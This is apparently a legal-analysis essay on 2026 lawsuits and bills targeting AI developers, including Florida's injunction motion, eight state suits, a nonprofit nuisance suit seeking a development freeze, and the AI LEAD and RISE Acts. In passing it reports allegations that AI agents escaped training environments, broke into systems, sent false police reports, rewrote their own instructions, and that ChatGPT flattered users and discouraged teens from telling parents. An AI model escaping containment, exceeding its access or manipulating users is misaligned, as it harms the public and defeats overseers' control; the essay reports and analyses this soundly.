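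OpenAI may have trouble getting an early appeal in the state courts. On 5 November a Florida appeals court refused to overturn an order allowing the state's suit accusing Meta of harming children to proceed. *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit* (Bolado, 2026) reports that Meta had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The appeals court could therefore leave the order in place without deciding whether Florida's claims were sound.

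### The request to stop new models

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six things he wanted the court to forbid. Some go well beyond the remedies he requested in June.

| What the order would forbid | What the June complaint said about it |
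|---|---|
| Developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval | Alleged poor safety testing, but requested no specific limit on development |
| Offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Alleged a lack of age checks and parental consent, but requested no general ban |
| Collecting data from Florida children under 13 without notice, consent and other protections | Requested a permanent order to the same effect |
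| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety or accuracy, or failing to warn users | Requested a permanent order against misrepresenting or hiding its risks |
| Presenting ChatGPT as having human attributes | Alleged that this was deceptive |
| Prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Alleged that ChatGPT's features promoted compulsive use |

The ban on new models is the hardest to justify. A temporary injunction normally keeps things as they are until trial, but this one would give Florida more before trial than it had clearly requested as a final remedy. Florida could amend its complaint, or argue that the ban falls under its general request for an end to unfair practices.

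The order would also cover "any" model, including a small one that transcribes speech. SB 1047 at least set size and cost thresholds and described the disasters it was meant to prevent. A judge who granted Florida's request would have to decide who was independent enough to approve a model and what standard the model had to meet. Without a standard, reviewers could approve or reject models as they chose.

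A party seeking a temporary injunction usually has to show that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm. Florida argues that its consumer law requires it to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by showing that it will probably win. Not having to prove irreparable harm would help Florida, because a judge might see no emergency. Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that work on its most capable models remained paused after an agent got out of a training environment and reached a public chatbot. But OpenAI can end the pause when it decides its safeguards are good enough, and Florida wants someone outside the company to make that decision.

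As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have heard or ruled on the motion. If that is right, OpenAI has been free to develop models without anyone else's approval for more than two months, even though the state asked for urgent action.

### Whether OpenAI's leaders asked for an order

Florida argues that an order would only give OpenAI's leaders what they wanted. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it writes in its motion, referring to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida also describes the case as a rare one in which the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction against them. In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

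The motion quotes several warnings from September. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that they would stay under human control. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that "broader interventions are required". Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and didn't think the company was on track to reduce it enough.

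These warnings are useful evidence. If a board member says that a catastrophe may be close, the company will have trouble arguing later that nobody could have foreseen it. The warnings are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's marketing claims that its products are safe.

But Altman and Pachocki didn't agree to this order. Altman described a condition that OpenAI should meet before training a model, but he did not say that an outsider chosen by a Florida court should decide whether the company had met it. Calling for a new law is also not an admission of having broken existing ones. The June complaint went too far in citing the leaders' belief that AI could cause human extinction as a reason to find ChatGPT's design defective. Such warnings are mostly about systems much more capable than the chatbot Floridians were using.

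If courts treat warnings as grounds for injunctions, executives will have a reason to stop giving them, just as van der Merwe and colleagues feared that liability would discourage companies from recording risks. Companies that sell shares to the public would still have to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic reportedly warns in the filing for its share sale that AI may threaten human existence. But lawyers will have checked a share filing line by line, and the public probably learns less from a warning there than it did from Christiano.

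OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a good policy argument, because if OpenAI alone has to wait for approval, its customers and engineers may move to a competitor that is no safer. But it is a weak defence in court, where a company can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors do the same thing.

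Suits against one company can still lead to wider rules, because a company that has to pay for a precaution would rather its competitors paid for it too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new child-safety measures in a settlement with nearly every state and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

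### Where a Florida order would apply

OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The part of Florida's consumer law that the motion relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order would have any force elsewhere. Courts can sometimes order a company to act outside their state, but Florida would have to overcome the wording of its statute and explain why one of its judges should supervise research in California. In State Farm v. Campbell, the Supreme Court said that states generally can't use punitive damages to punish conduct outside their borders. OpenAI could make a similar argument against an injunction.

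Florida would have a better chance with a narrower order that barred OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until an independent reviewer had approved it. OpenAI might then have every model reviewed, because Florida is too large a market to give up. This version of the order is the most likely to survive an appeal, but it would do little about the danger that the motion emphasises. It would not stop an agent from escaping during a test in California before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

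California can avoid this problem because OpenAI is based there. The state's suit also directly targets OpenAI's testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it keeps them under strict control. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI gave false assurances about its testing, a consumer-protection claim could cover a danger that arose before the product went on sale.

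California seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named companies, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could get more by counting misleading statements too, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction on testing would probably improve safety the most, and California's courts are much better able to enforce one than Florida's.

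### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states also blame OpenAI for agents that hacked other companies and wrote themselves new instructions, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

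The states want financial penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI "can ensure those models are aligned with human values". Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which credits Reuters for the detail about the ban, attributes the request to the states as a group without saying which ones made it.

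Such an order would be even harder to apply than Florida's. A judge would have to decide whether a model improves itself if it writes some of the code for training its successor while engineers check the work. There is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values, and people disagree about what those values are. Nobody can yet "ensure" alignment, so a court that took the wording literally would impose a ban. Florida's demand for an outside reviewer would at least give OpenAI a way to get permission.

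OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people, and in August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The Associated Press reported in Fortune that all of the states' allegations might predate that change. The timing matters more for an injunction, which has to deal with the current product, than for penalties, which cover past conduct. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

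### The Meta cases as a model

Commentators see the earlier cases against Meta as the template. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury that penalised Meta $375 million for misleading the public about safety must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Iowa could find it harder to reach that many. Its consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation, but repeating the same conduct to more people doesn't by itself count as a new violation.

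The largest result came from suits that attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023. Meta settled those suits and other states' claims in August 2026, in a deal that could cost it up to $18 billion. These cases suggest that states have the money and patience to take on a very large company, and that a settlement can lead to changes in a product as well as a payment.

Meta's settlement is less encouraging about speed, since it came almost three years after the states sued. At that pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end in the second half of 2029. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced its current models several times, whereas Instagram was recognisably the same product throughout its case. The settlement's terms were about protecting children on existing platforms, so they don't show that a consumer-protection suit can control what a company builds next.

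OpenAI will probably repeat some of Meta's defences. Newsroom America expects it to argue that ChatGPT's words are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that the company has since added protections. The free speech defence would be weaker against claims about OpenAI's own advertising, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. The defence could seriously hinder orders about how ChatGPT talks to people, such as the one Florida is seeking to stop it from seeming human.

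### Party politics and elections

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans, and Arizona's was a Democrat. Newsroom America, drawing on the newsletter Platformer, said this gave the issue "a notable partisan cast" and noted that 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. In June, *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* (Atterbury and Leonard, 2026) had also presented Florida's suit as part of a conservative state's campaign against AI companies. The Associated Press report in Fortune began with the alleged harm to children and adults.

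The partisan label seemed less accurate a month later, when California's Democratic attorney general sued. He also had an economic reason not to sue. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). New York, whose attorney general is a Democrat, was also leading a 42-state investigation of OpenAI. The Republicans who sued were at odds with the Republican White House, which had urged Congress in March to override burdensome state AI laws.

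*Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) said in June that it wasn't yet clear whether Florida was a leader or an outlier. Nine more states sued within six months, so Florida now looks more like a leader. The paper also noted the concern that liability imposed state by state could hold back American AI development. Ten courts could give OpenAI conflicting instructions. For instance, one might let it train a model that an outside reviewer had approved, while another might forbid the same model because OpenAI couldn't guarantee its values.

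The timing of the suits gives some support to the suspicion that elected prosecutors sue unpopular companies to win votes. Six of the eight states that sued on 14 October were due to elect an attorney general on 3 November, as was Florida, where the election came five weeks after Uthmeier's motion. But the suits also came soon after the July break-ins and Meta's August settlement, either of which could explain the timing. California held its election on the same day and did not sue until thirteen days later.

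A related objection is that an attorney general may use a court to get what legislators haven't enacted. Earlier in 2026, Florida's legislature considered two attempts at AI regulation backed by Governor Ron DeSantis. His proposed AI bill of rights, which included parental controls, had not become law when Florida sued. A judge can apply the state's existing ban on unfair practices to a new product without doing the legislature's job. But requiring outside approval for every new model is closer to creating a licensing system, and legislators would normally decide who runs one and what it covers.

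An attorney general's motives don't make the allegations false, and a judge still has to test them, but those motives may affect what the state asks for. A politician who wants attention can gain as much from demanding a sweeping order that no court will grant as from winning a modest one. Uthmeier's request to control all of OpenAI's model development is open to that criticism. The criticism applies much less to his requests about children's data and misleading safety claims, because they fit the statute and apply to what OpenAI does in Florida.

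## Suits to stop AI development before a disaster

In 2025 Hawaii resident Tam Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI from offering ChatGPT and its other products in the state. He wanted a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction that lasts until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. Hunt explained why in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American essay that Today Headline reprinted. He had worked with state legislators for two years on a proposed Office of AI Safety, but the effort failed early.

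Hunt claimed that OpenAI's systems were defectively designed, that the company had been negligent and failed to warn people, and that releasing ever more capable systems without adequate safety measures was a public nuisance. The ban he wanted would have ended once OpenAI gave 20 per cent of its resources to safety research, as it had once promised, and followed its own published plan for handling AI as intelligent as people. He also wanted better oversight of the company, safeguards for elections, and protection for Hawaii's culture and natural resources.

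In its first response, OpenAI argued that the court should dismiss the case because regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Under the political question doctrine, federal courts stay out of disputes that the Constitution assigns to the other branches or that no workable legal standard can settle. Hunt replied in his essay that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. That is a weak legal answer, because the doctrine doesn't depend on how well politicians do their jobs. A more useful reply would have been that courts routinely decide whether a product's design is defective, and that the product's importance doesn't make the question political. OpenAI's argument was stronger against the order Hunt wanted, because no law gives a judge a basis for requiring a company to devote 20 per cent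 of its resources to safety research rather than 10.

Hunt would also have needed standing. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" before someone can sue over it in federal court. The harms Hunt wrote about, misinformation and job disruption that AI might cause within five to seven years, threaten nearly everyone in Hawaii. In April 2026, the federal court in Hawaii found that even the US government lacked standing when it sued to block the state's case against fossil fuel companies, because the future harm it feared was hypothetical, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General's *State of Hawaiʻi Prevails* (2026).

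No court appears to have granted Hunt's order.

### The November 2026 complaint

Four nonprofits made a broader attempt on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists their lawyers, who include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from LASST, the group already suing OpenAI over the July break-ins.

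California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. If a company breaks a pollution rule that only officials can enforce, for example, someone who lost money as a result can often sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under it, but they can ask for an injunction or for the return of money the company took from them. The law is therefore best suited to people who want to stop a practice.

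According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the nonprofits allege that the five companies violate three California public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, describes a single claim under the Unfair Competition Law, centred on public nuisance. The frontier AI policy offers the suit less support if it comes from SB 53, because that law requires developers to publish safety plans but doesn't forbid them to build dangerous models.

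As part of their evidence, the nonprofits allege that AI agents have already tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gotten into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

The rest comes largely from people in the industry. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. In the week of the suit, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The nonprofits also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Hunt quoted it too but conceded that Altman was probably joking.

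The nonprofits want an immediate injunction stopping each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They also want limits on AI that does AI research, but accounts of this request differ. Nagle reports that it would bar AI systems from autonomously directing the research. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* describes a ban on work on AI built to keep improving without human oversight. If an AI system chose the experiments and an engineer reviewed the results each evening, the company might violate the rule Nagle reports but not the one Legal Reader describes.

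Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have filed a defence, and no judge appears to have ruled on the suit.

Much of the press borrowed the plaintiffs' vocabulary. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* took two adjectives from them, including "insane", which Atkins (2026) also used in a legal trade publication, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* and Athrappully quoted the complaint at length but did not quote any independent lawyer on whether it could succeed. Law360 had asked lawyers a similar question in September and summarized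 their answer as "Not So Fast" in the headline of *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

### Whether the nonprofits have lost anything

California once let almost anyone sue under its Unfair Competition Law. In 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses, voters limited it to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026), which they blame on "near-daily crises" caused by the companies' models (Hayes, *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*).

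The state Supreme Court's 2023 decision in favour of a doctors' association helps them. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The court held that this staff time could count as a loss, as long as the association spent it pursuing its existing mission and not preparing for the lawsuit.

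The companies could use that rule to challenge each plaintiff. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on the dangers of AI, so a judge might see its response to a break-in as part of its ordinary work. Heat Initiative campaigns to protect children online and can more easily show that it had other plans. But the harm to children it describes, such as chatbots that push them towards suicide, comes from products already on sale, which a freeze would not remove.

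The nonprofits can answer that a case usually needs only one plaintiff with standing, and that California's courts accept a very small loss as grounds for it. Standing is therefore probably their easiest problem. It would have been much harder to establish in federal court, where the Supreme Court said in 2024 that an organisation that opposes something "cannot spend its way into standing".

### Whether the danger is too speculative

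Courts sometimes stop an activity before it causes a disaster. In the 1970s a company with state permits buried toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine next to Wilsonville, a village in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape, or that some of the chemicals could mix and explode. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, reasoning that a court doesn't have to wait for a disaster that is highly likely. California's courts don't have to follow that decision, but it shows that the nonprofits are asking for something judges have done before.

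The Wilsonville experts were discussing chemicals and mines whose behaviour others had studied for decades. Nobody has watched an AI system cause a catastrophe, and the companies could find eminent scientists who doubt that one ever will. The nonprofits can reply that some of the people predicting a catastrophe run the companies being sued, and a company can't easily dismiss a danger as speculation if its own chief executive has estimated its probability. Common Dreams also cites a warning from David Robinson, a safety official who resigned from OpenAI, that the risks are much larger than a single nuclear meltdown.

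The number may not help a judge much, though. Amodei's 25 per cent covers the whole future of AI and has no date. It isn't an estimate of how dangerous Anthropic's next model would be, which is the model the order would stop.

A court would also have to ask how much a freeze would reduce the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If a one-year freeze cut the chance of that catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If other developers carried on and the freeze cut the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would prevent $100 million. The freeze could easily cost the five companies and their customers more than that. A court couldn't use executives' estimates of the total risk to tell which figure is closer to the truth, because those estimates don't measure how much a freeze would reduce the risk.

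The nonprofits could reply that other developers copy these five, so halting frontier development would slow everyone. This is plausible, but they would need evidence that it applies to Chinese companies, which no California judge can order to stop.

California's rule on injunctions before trial helps the nonprofits more. A judge weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win against the harm each side would suffer while waiting for trial, and a very strong showing on one can partly make up for weakness on the other. The companies would lose time and money if the judge granted an injunction, but if the nonprofits are right about the danger, denying it could expose the public to harm that no later payment could repair. Anthropic's warning about insurance supports the nonprofits on this point.

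Some people who fear that AI systems could cause human extinction have asked whether building them is already reckless endangerment, the crime of putting others in serious danger. Firing a gun into the air can qualify even if the bullet hits nobody, and building a bridge from poor materials might too. They accept that American courts prefer to act against conduct closely resembling something that has killed people before. They suggest citing deaths that chatbots have allegedly contributed to, or bringing a case in a country such as Canada, where prosecutions for endangering the public are said to be more common. The chatbot deaths would be poor evidence, since a teenager's suicide is little indication of whether a future model could escape human control. In the United States, a prosecutor would also have to agree to bring the charge.

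The break-ins are better evidence because they actually happened and involved a loss of control. But most of them were failures of containment, so they would justify an order to contain agents properly, which is close to what LASST wants from OpenAI. To win a freeze, the nonprofits have to show that no lesser precaution would work. They allege that the companies have "no reliable method" of controlling their systems, and a judge would probably spend most of a trial on that claim.

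### Whether building a model is a public nuisance

California defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In a 1997 case about a street gang, the state Supreme Court said that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, which generally means the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

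In Public Citizen's press release *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), which Orlando Advocate reprinted, Platkin says the companies create a nuisance by knowingly developing systems that pose catastrophic risk. He also says it is "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect". That can't be right, because carmakers can legally sell cars even though they know some customers will die in crashes.

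His narrower theory is more respectable. Lawyers have long treated storing explosives in the middle of a city as a public nuisance, even if they never go off. That counters the objection the companies will raise, that a model in training interferes with nobody until it escapes or someone misuses it. Freedom from a bioweapon attack is also clearly a right that the public shares.

The explosives comparison is weaker on social value. A warehouse can move out of town and still supply the same dynamite, but moving wouldn't help an AI developer because distance doesn't contain an escaped agent. Stopping the work would also delay any good the next model might do. Athrappully quotes Mark Zuckerberg's August prediction that AI, like earlier advances, would leave more people sharing "greater prosperity, health, and freedom".

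The nonprofits can point out that the order they seek would leave every current model in use. The companies would then have to defend only the extra benefit of better models, not everything that people already do with ChatGPT or Claude. This is a good answer for a freeze of a few months, but it gets weaker the longer the freeze lasts, because the benefits that people miss keep growing.

Earlier nuisance suits against whole industries have had mixed results.

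| Case | What the plaintiffs wanted | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead paint, Rhode Island (2008) | Manufacturers to clean up homes | Lost on appeal | No public right at stake, and the makers no longer controlled the paint |
| Climate, American Electric Power v. Connecticut (2011) | A limit on five power companies' emissions | Lost in the Supreme Court | Congress had given the job to the Environmental Protection Agency |
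| Lead paint, California (2017) | A fund to clean up homes | Largely won on appeal, then settled for $305 million | The companies had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous |
| Opioids, Oklahoma (2021) | Johnson & Johnson to pay for the state's response | Lost on appeal | Nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product |
| Opioids, San Francisco (2022) | Walgreens to help repair the damage | Won at trial, then settled for about $230 million | Pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |

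Both successful cases were in California, which is encouraging for the nonprofits. The lead paint ruling is particularly useful because the court focused on what the companies knew when they promoted the paint, and AI executives have been far more open about the dangers of their products than the paint makers were.

Plaintiffs should have less trouble showing control of the product than they did in Rhode Island. A paint company can't recall what is already on someone's walls, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls. Lack of control would be a stronger defence for a company that has published a model's weights, although it still controls what it trains next.

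However, the successful plaintiffs also had the advantage of being local governments that sued over children who had already been poisoned and people who had already become addicted. They wanted money to clean up the damage. None asked a judge to stop an industry from making a better product because it might do harm later.

The climate case is closer to the AI suit. Several states, New York City and some land trusts asked a judge to make useful businesses cut their emissions, mainly to prevent future harm. They lost because Congress had already put an agency in charge of emissions. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, so the same reasoning would not defeat the nonprofits. Still, later climate suits have mostly avoided asking for limits on emissions. Hawaii wants damages for what it calls decades of deceptive marketing by fossil fuel companies, and its attorney general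 stressed in April 2026 that the state was not trying to regulate emissions. The nonprofits are making the more ambitious request that a court restrict the activity itself, and there is no example of such a claim succeeding against an industry this large.

### Whether elected officials should decide

The political question doctrine that OpenAI used against Hunt applies in federal courts, but California judges have a similar power. They can decline to decide a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would mean setting complex economic policy or doing an agency's work. In 2001 an appeals court refused to rule on whether a health insurer's method of paying for care was unfair, because it would have had to judge how the state financed health care.

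A freeze on AI looks like the same sort of decision. The companies can also argue that California's elected officials have already considered the matter. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature then passed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. ABC News reported the suit in the context of the midterm elections, in which Democrats who want AI regulation won control of Congress. A cautious judge could give the new Congress a chance to act first.

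Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, says the suit asks the court only to "apply existing law". He has a point. Legislators wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that it would cover harmful practices nobody had thought to list, and SB 53 doesn't give anyone permission to create a nuisance. If a court-ordered freeze turned out to be a mistake, California's legislature could pass a statute to end it within months, whereas nobody could reverse the catastrophe that the nonprofits fear.

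That reply justifies a short pause better than a long one. An indefinite freeze would leave one trial judge in charge of a technology used worldwide, and that judge would face the same problems of expertise that judges already have in ordinary AI cases.

A court order to stop would at least put AI companies in a much safer position under antitrust law than an understanding among themselves. On 12 September Amodei called for developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal pact among competitors that made their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust risk and asked the government to mediate or grant a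 narrow waiver. The order the nonprofits seek would also bind all five companies, whereas Florida's request for outside approval of new models applies only to OpenAI.

### How a judge would define and supervise a freeze

An order has to be clear enough for a company to know whether it is complying. "More capable" is unclear because a model can be better at one thing and worse at another. The numbers in this invented example are scores out of 100.

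| Test | Current model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| Medical questions | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Hacking | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| Average | 73.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

If the order banned any model that beat the current one on any test, it would block both new models, including A, which is safer and translates better. If it compared average scores, it would allow both, including B, which is much better at hacking. A limit on hacking alone would allow A and block B. That seems the most sensible result, but such a limit is a safety rule about one dangerous ability, not a freeze on AI development. The judge would need similar rules for biology, deception and anything else that could cause a disaster.

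Developers also can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they train it. To stop a company in time, a judge would have to use something measurable before training, such as the amount of computing power. SB 1047 set a computing-power threshold, which critics said would soon be out of date. A company can also improve an existing model without training a new one, by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer. The judge would have to decide whether that counted as development.

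Comparing each company only with itself is also a problem. If Meta's best model were a year behind OpenAI's, Meta could not build a model as good as the one OpenAI was already selling. That would protect OpenAI's lead without making anyone much safer. One ceiling for all five companies would be fairer, but the companies behind could keep developing until they reached it.

The nonprofits' best precedent for supervision is the Microsoft antitrust case. Under a 2002 judgment, three technical experts with access to Microsoft's source code checked until 2011 whether the company was following the court's rules. So a court can supervise a software company even if the judge can't write code. But Microsoft had negotiated most of the judgment's terms with the government, and they dealt with matters such as sharing technical information with rivals. Inspectors for an AI freeze would have to find secret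 training runs at five companies that might not want to be inspected.

The judge would also need to say when the freeze ends. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants it to last until the technology is "under control" and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". There is no agreed test for the first condition and no way for a court to measure the second. A judge could instead set a fixed period, perhaps six months, and make the nonprofits prove their case again before extending it.

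Money may be the most immediate obstacle. California law normally requires a private plaintiff who wins an injunction before trial to post security, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a judge estimated those losses at $1 billion for each of the five companies, the nonprofits would have to guarantee $5 billion. They could avoid this by waiting for a permanent injunction after a trial, but that might take years. Meanwhile, the companies would keep building. If the court then froze development at "current" models, those models could be far more capable than the ones that alarmed the nonprofits in November 2026.

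## Bills in the United States to widen or narrow the right to sue

The nonprofits have to fit frontier AI into a nuisance law that legislators wrote for other dangers, but a legislature can change who may sue and for what. Since 2025, American legislators have proposed some bills that would give injured people new claims against AI companies and others that would protect companies that publish safety information or pass an audit.

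### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It would treat every AI system as a product and let people sue its developer in federal court. A company could no longer argue, as Character did in Garcia's case, that it was only providing a service.

An injured person could win in four ways. They could show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, that it failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions and warnings, or that the system didn't meet a specific promise made about it. They could also rely on strict liability if the system was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

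This is much narrower than the strict liability Weil wants, because the injured person still has to prove a defect. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff must normally show a reasonable alternative, but the bill waives that requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The rule about alternatives refers to the negligence claim but not the strict liability claim, so courts would have to decide whether a plaintiff could avoid the rule by choosing strict liability.

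Other clauses deal with problems from earlier cases. "Design" includes training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't argue that an agent's hacking was unrelated to the agent's design. A court could infer a defect from the type of accident, much as Lior suggested for agents that escape from tests. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to make users give up the right to sue. If a developer was bankrupt, a business that had deployed its system could be liable in its place. That would help people hurt by a bankrupt company's model in another company's app, but not Character's users, because Character ran its own app.

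Hugging Face might be unable to sue under the bill, because the clause that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. However, the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes companies.

The bill also covers far more than frontier models. Its definition includes any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a navigation app. It sets no minimum company size, so a two-person start-up would face the same rules as OpenAI.

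The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened before then. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that this could be unfair to companies and raise constitutional problems. Covering past injuries would also do little for safety, because a company can't go back and take more care.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) three months earlier. It would protect AI developers from suits over their products' errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, used the product to serve a client. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a liability shield in return for transparency.

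To qualify for this safe harbour, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including prompts hidden from users, and warn professionals about known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction. Outside researchers would learn a lot from these disclosures. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that said it had advised Lummis's office on the draft, pointed out that a company could decline the safe harbour, accept liability and keep everything secret.

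The shield doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer can also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, if the missing update then causes harm. So a developer that learned on 1 March that its product misread engineering tables could wait until 31 March to tell engineers and still keep the shield, unless a court thought the delay reckless.

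The RISE Act's definition of an error includes false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Negligence law is mainly meant to prevent foreseeable harm, so the bill would protect some careless developers as well as unlucky ones, as long as they disclosed enough.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office correctly said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". For example, it wouldn't affect the Raines' suit, because Adam was using ChatGPT himself and not as a professional's client.

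### The same accident under each set of rules

In a hypothetical case, a café owner called Marsh hires a structural engineer to design a balcony. The engineer's AI tool underestimates the load, and the balcony collapses under Marsh. Her medical bills and lost earnings total $600,000. The engineer has $250,000 of insurance and no other money.

Under existing state law, Marsh could sue the engineer for professional negligence and the developer for negligence or a defective product. In California, AB 316 would keep the developer from blaming the AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) examined AB 316 while it was still a bill. If a jury gives the engineer 60 per cent of the blame and the developer 40 per cent, in a state where each pays only its own share, the engineer owes $360,000 but can pay only $250,000. The developer pays $240,000, so Marsh collects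 $490,000.

Under the RISE Act, a developer that met the conditions would pay nothing, and Marsh would collect $250,000. Marsh would collect nothing if the engineer had checked the tool's work as carefully as a competent engineer would.

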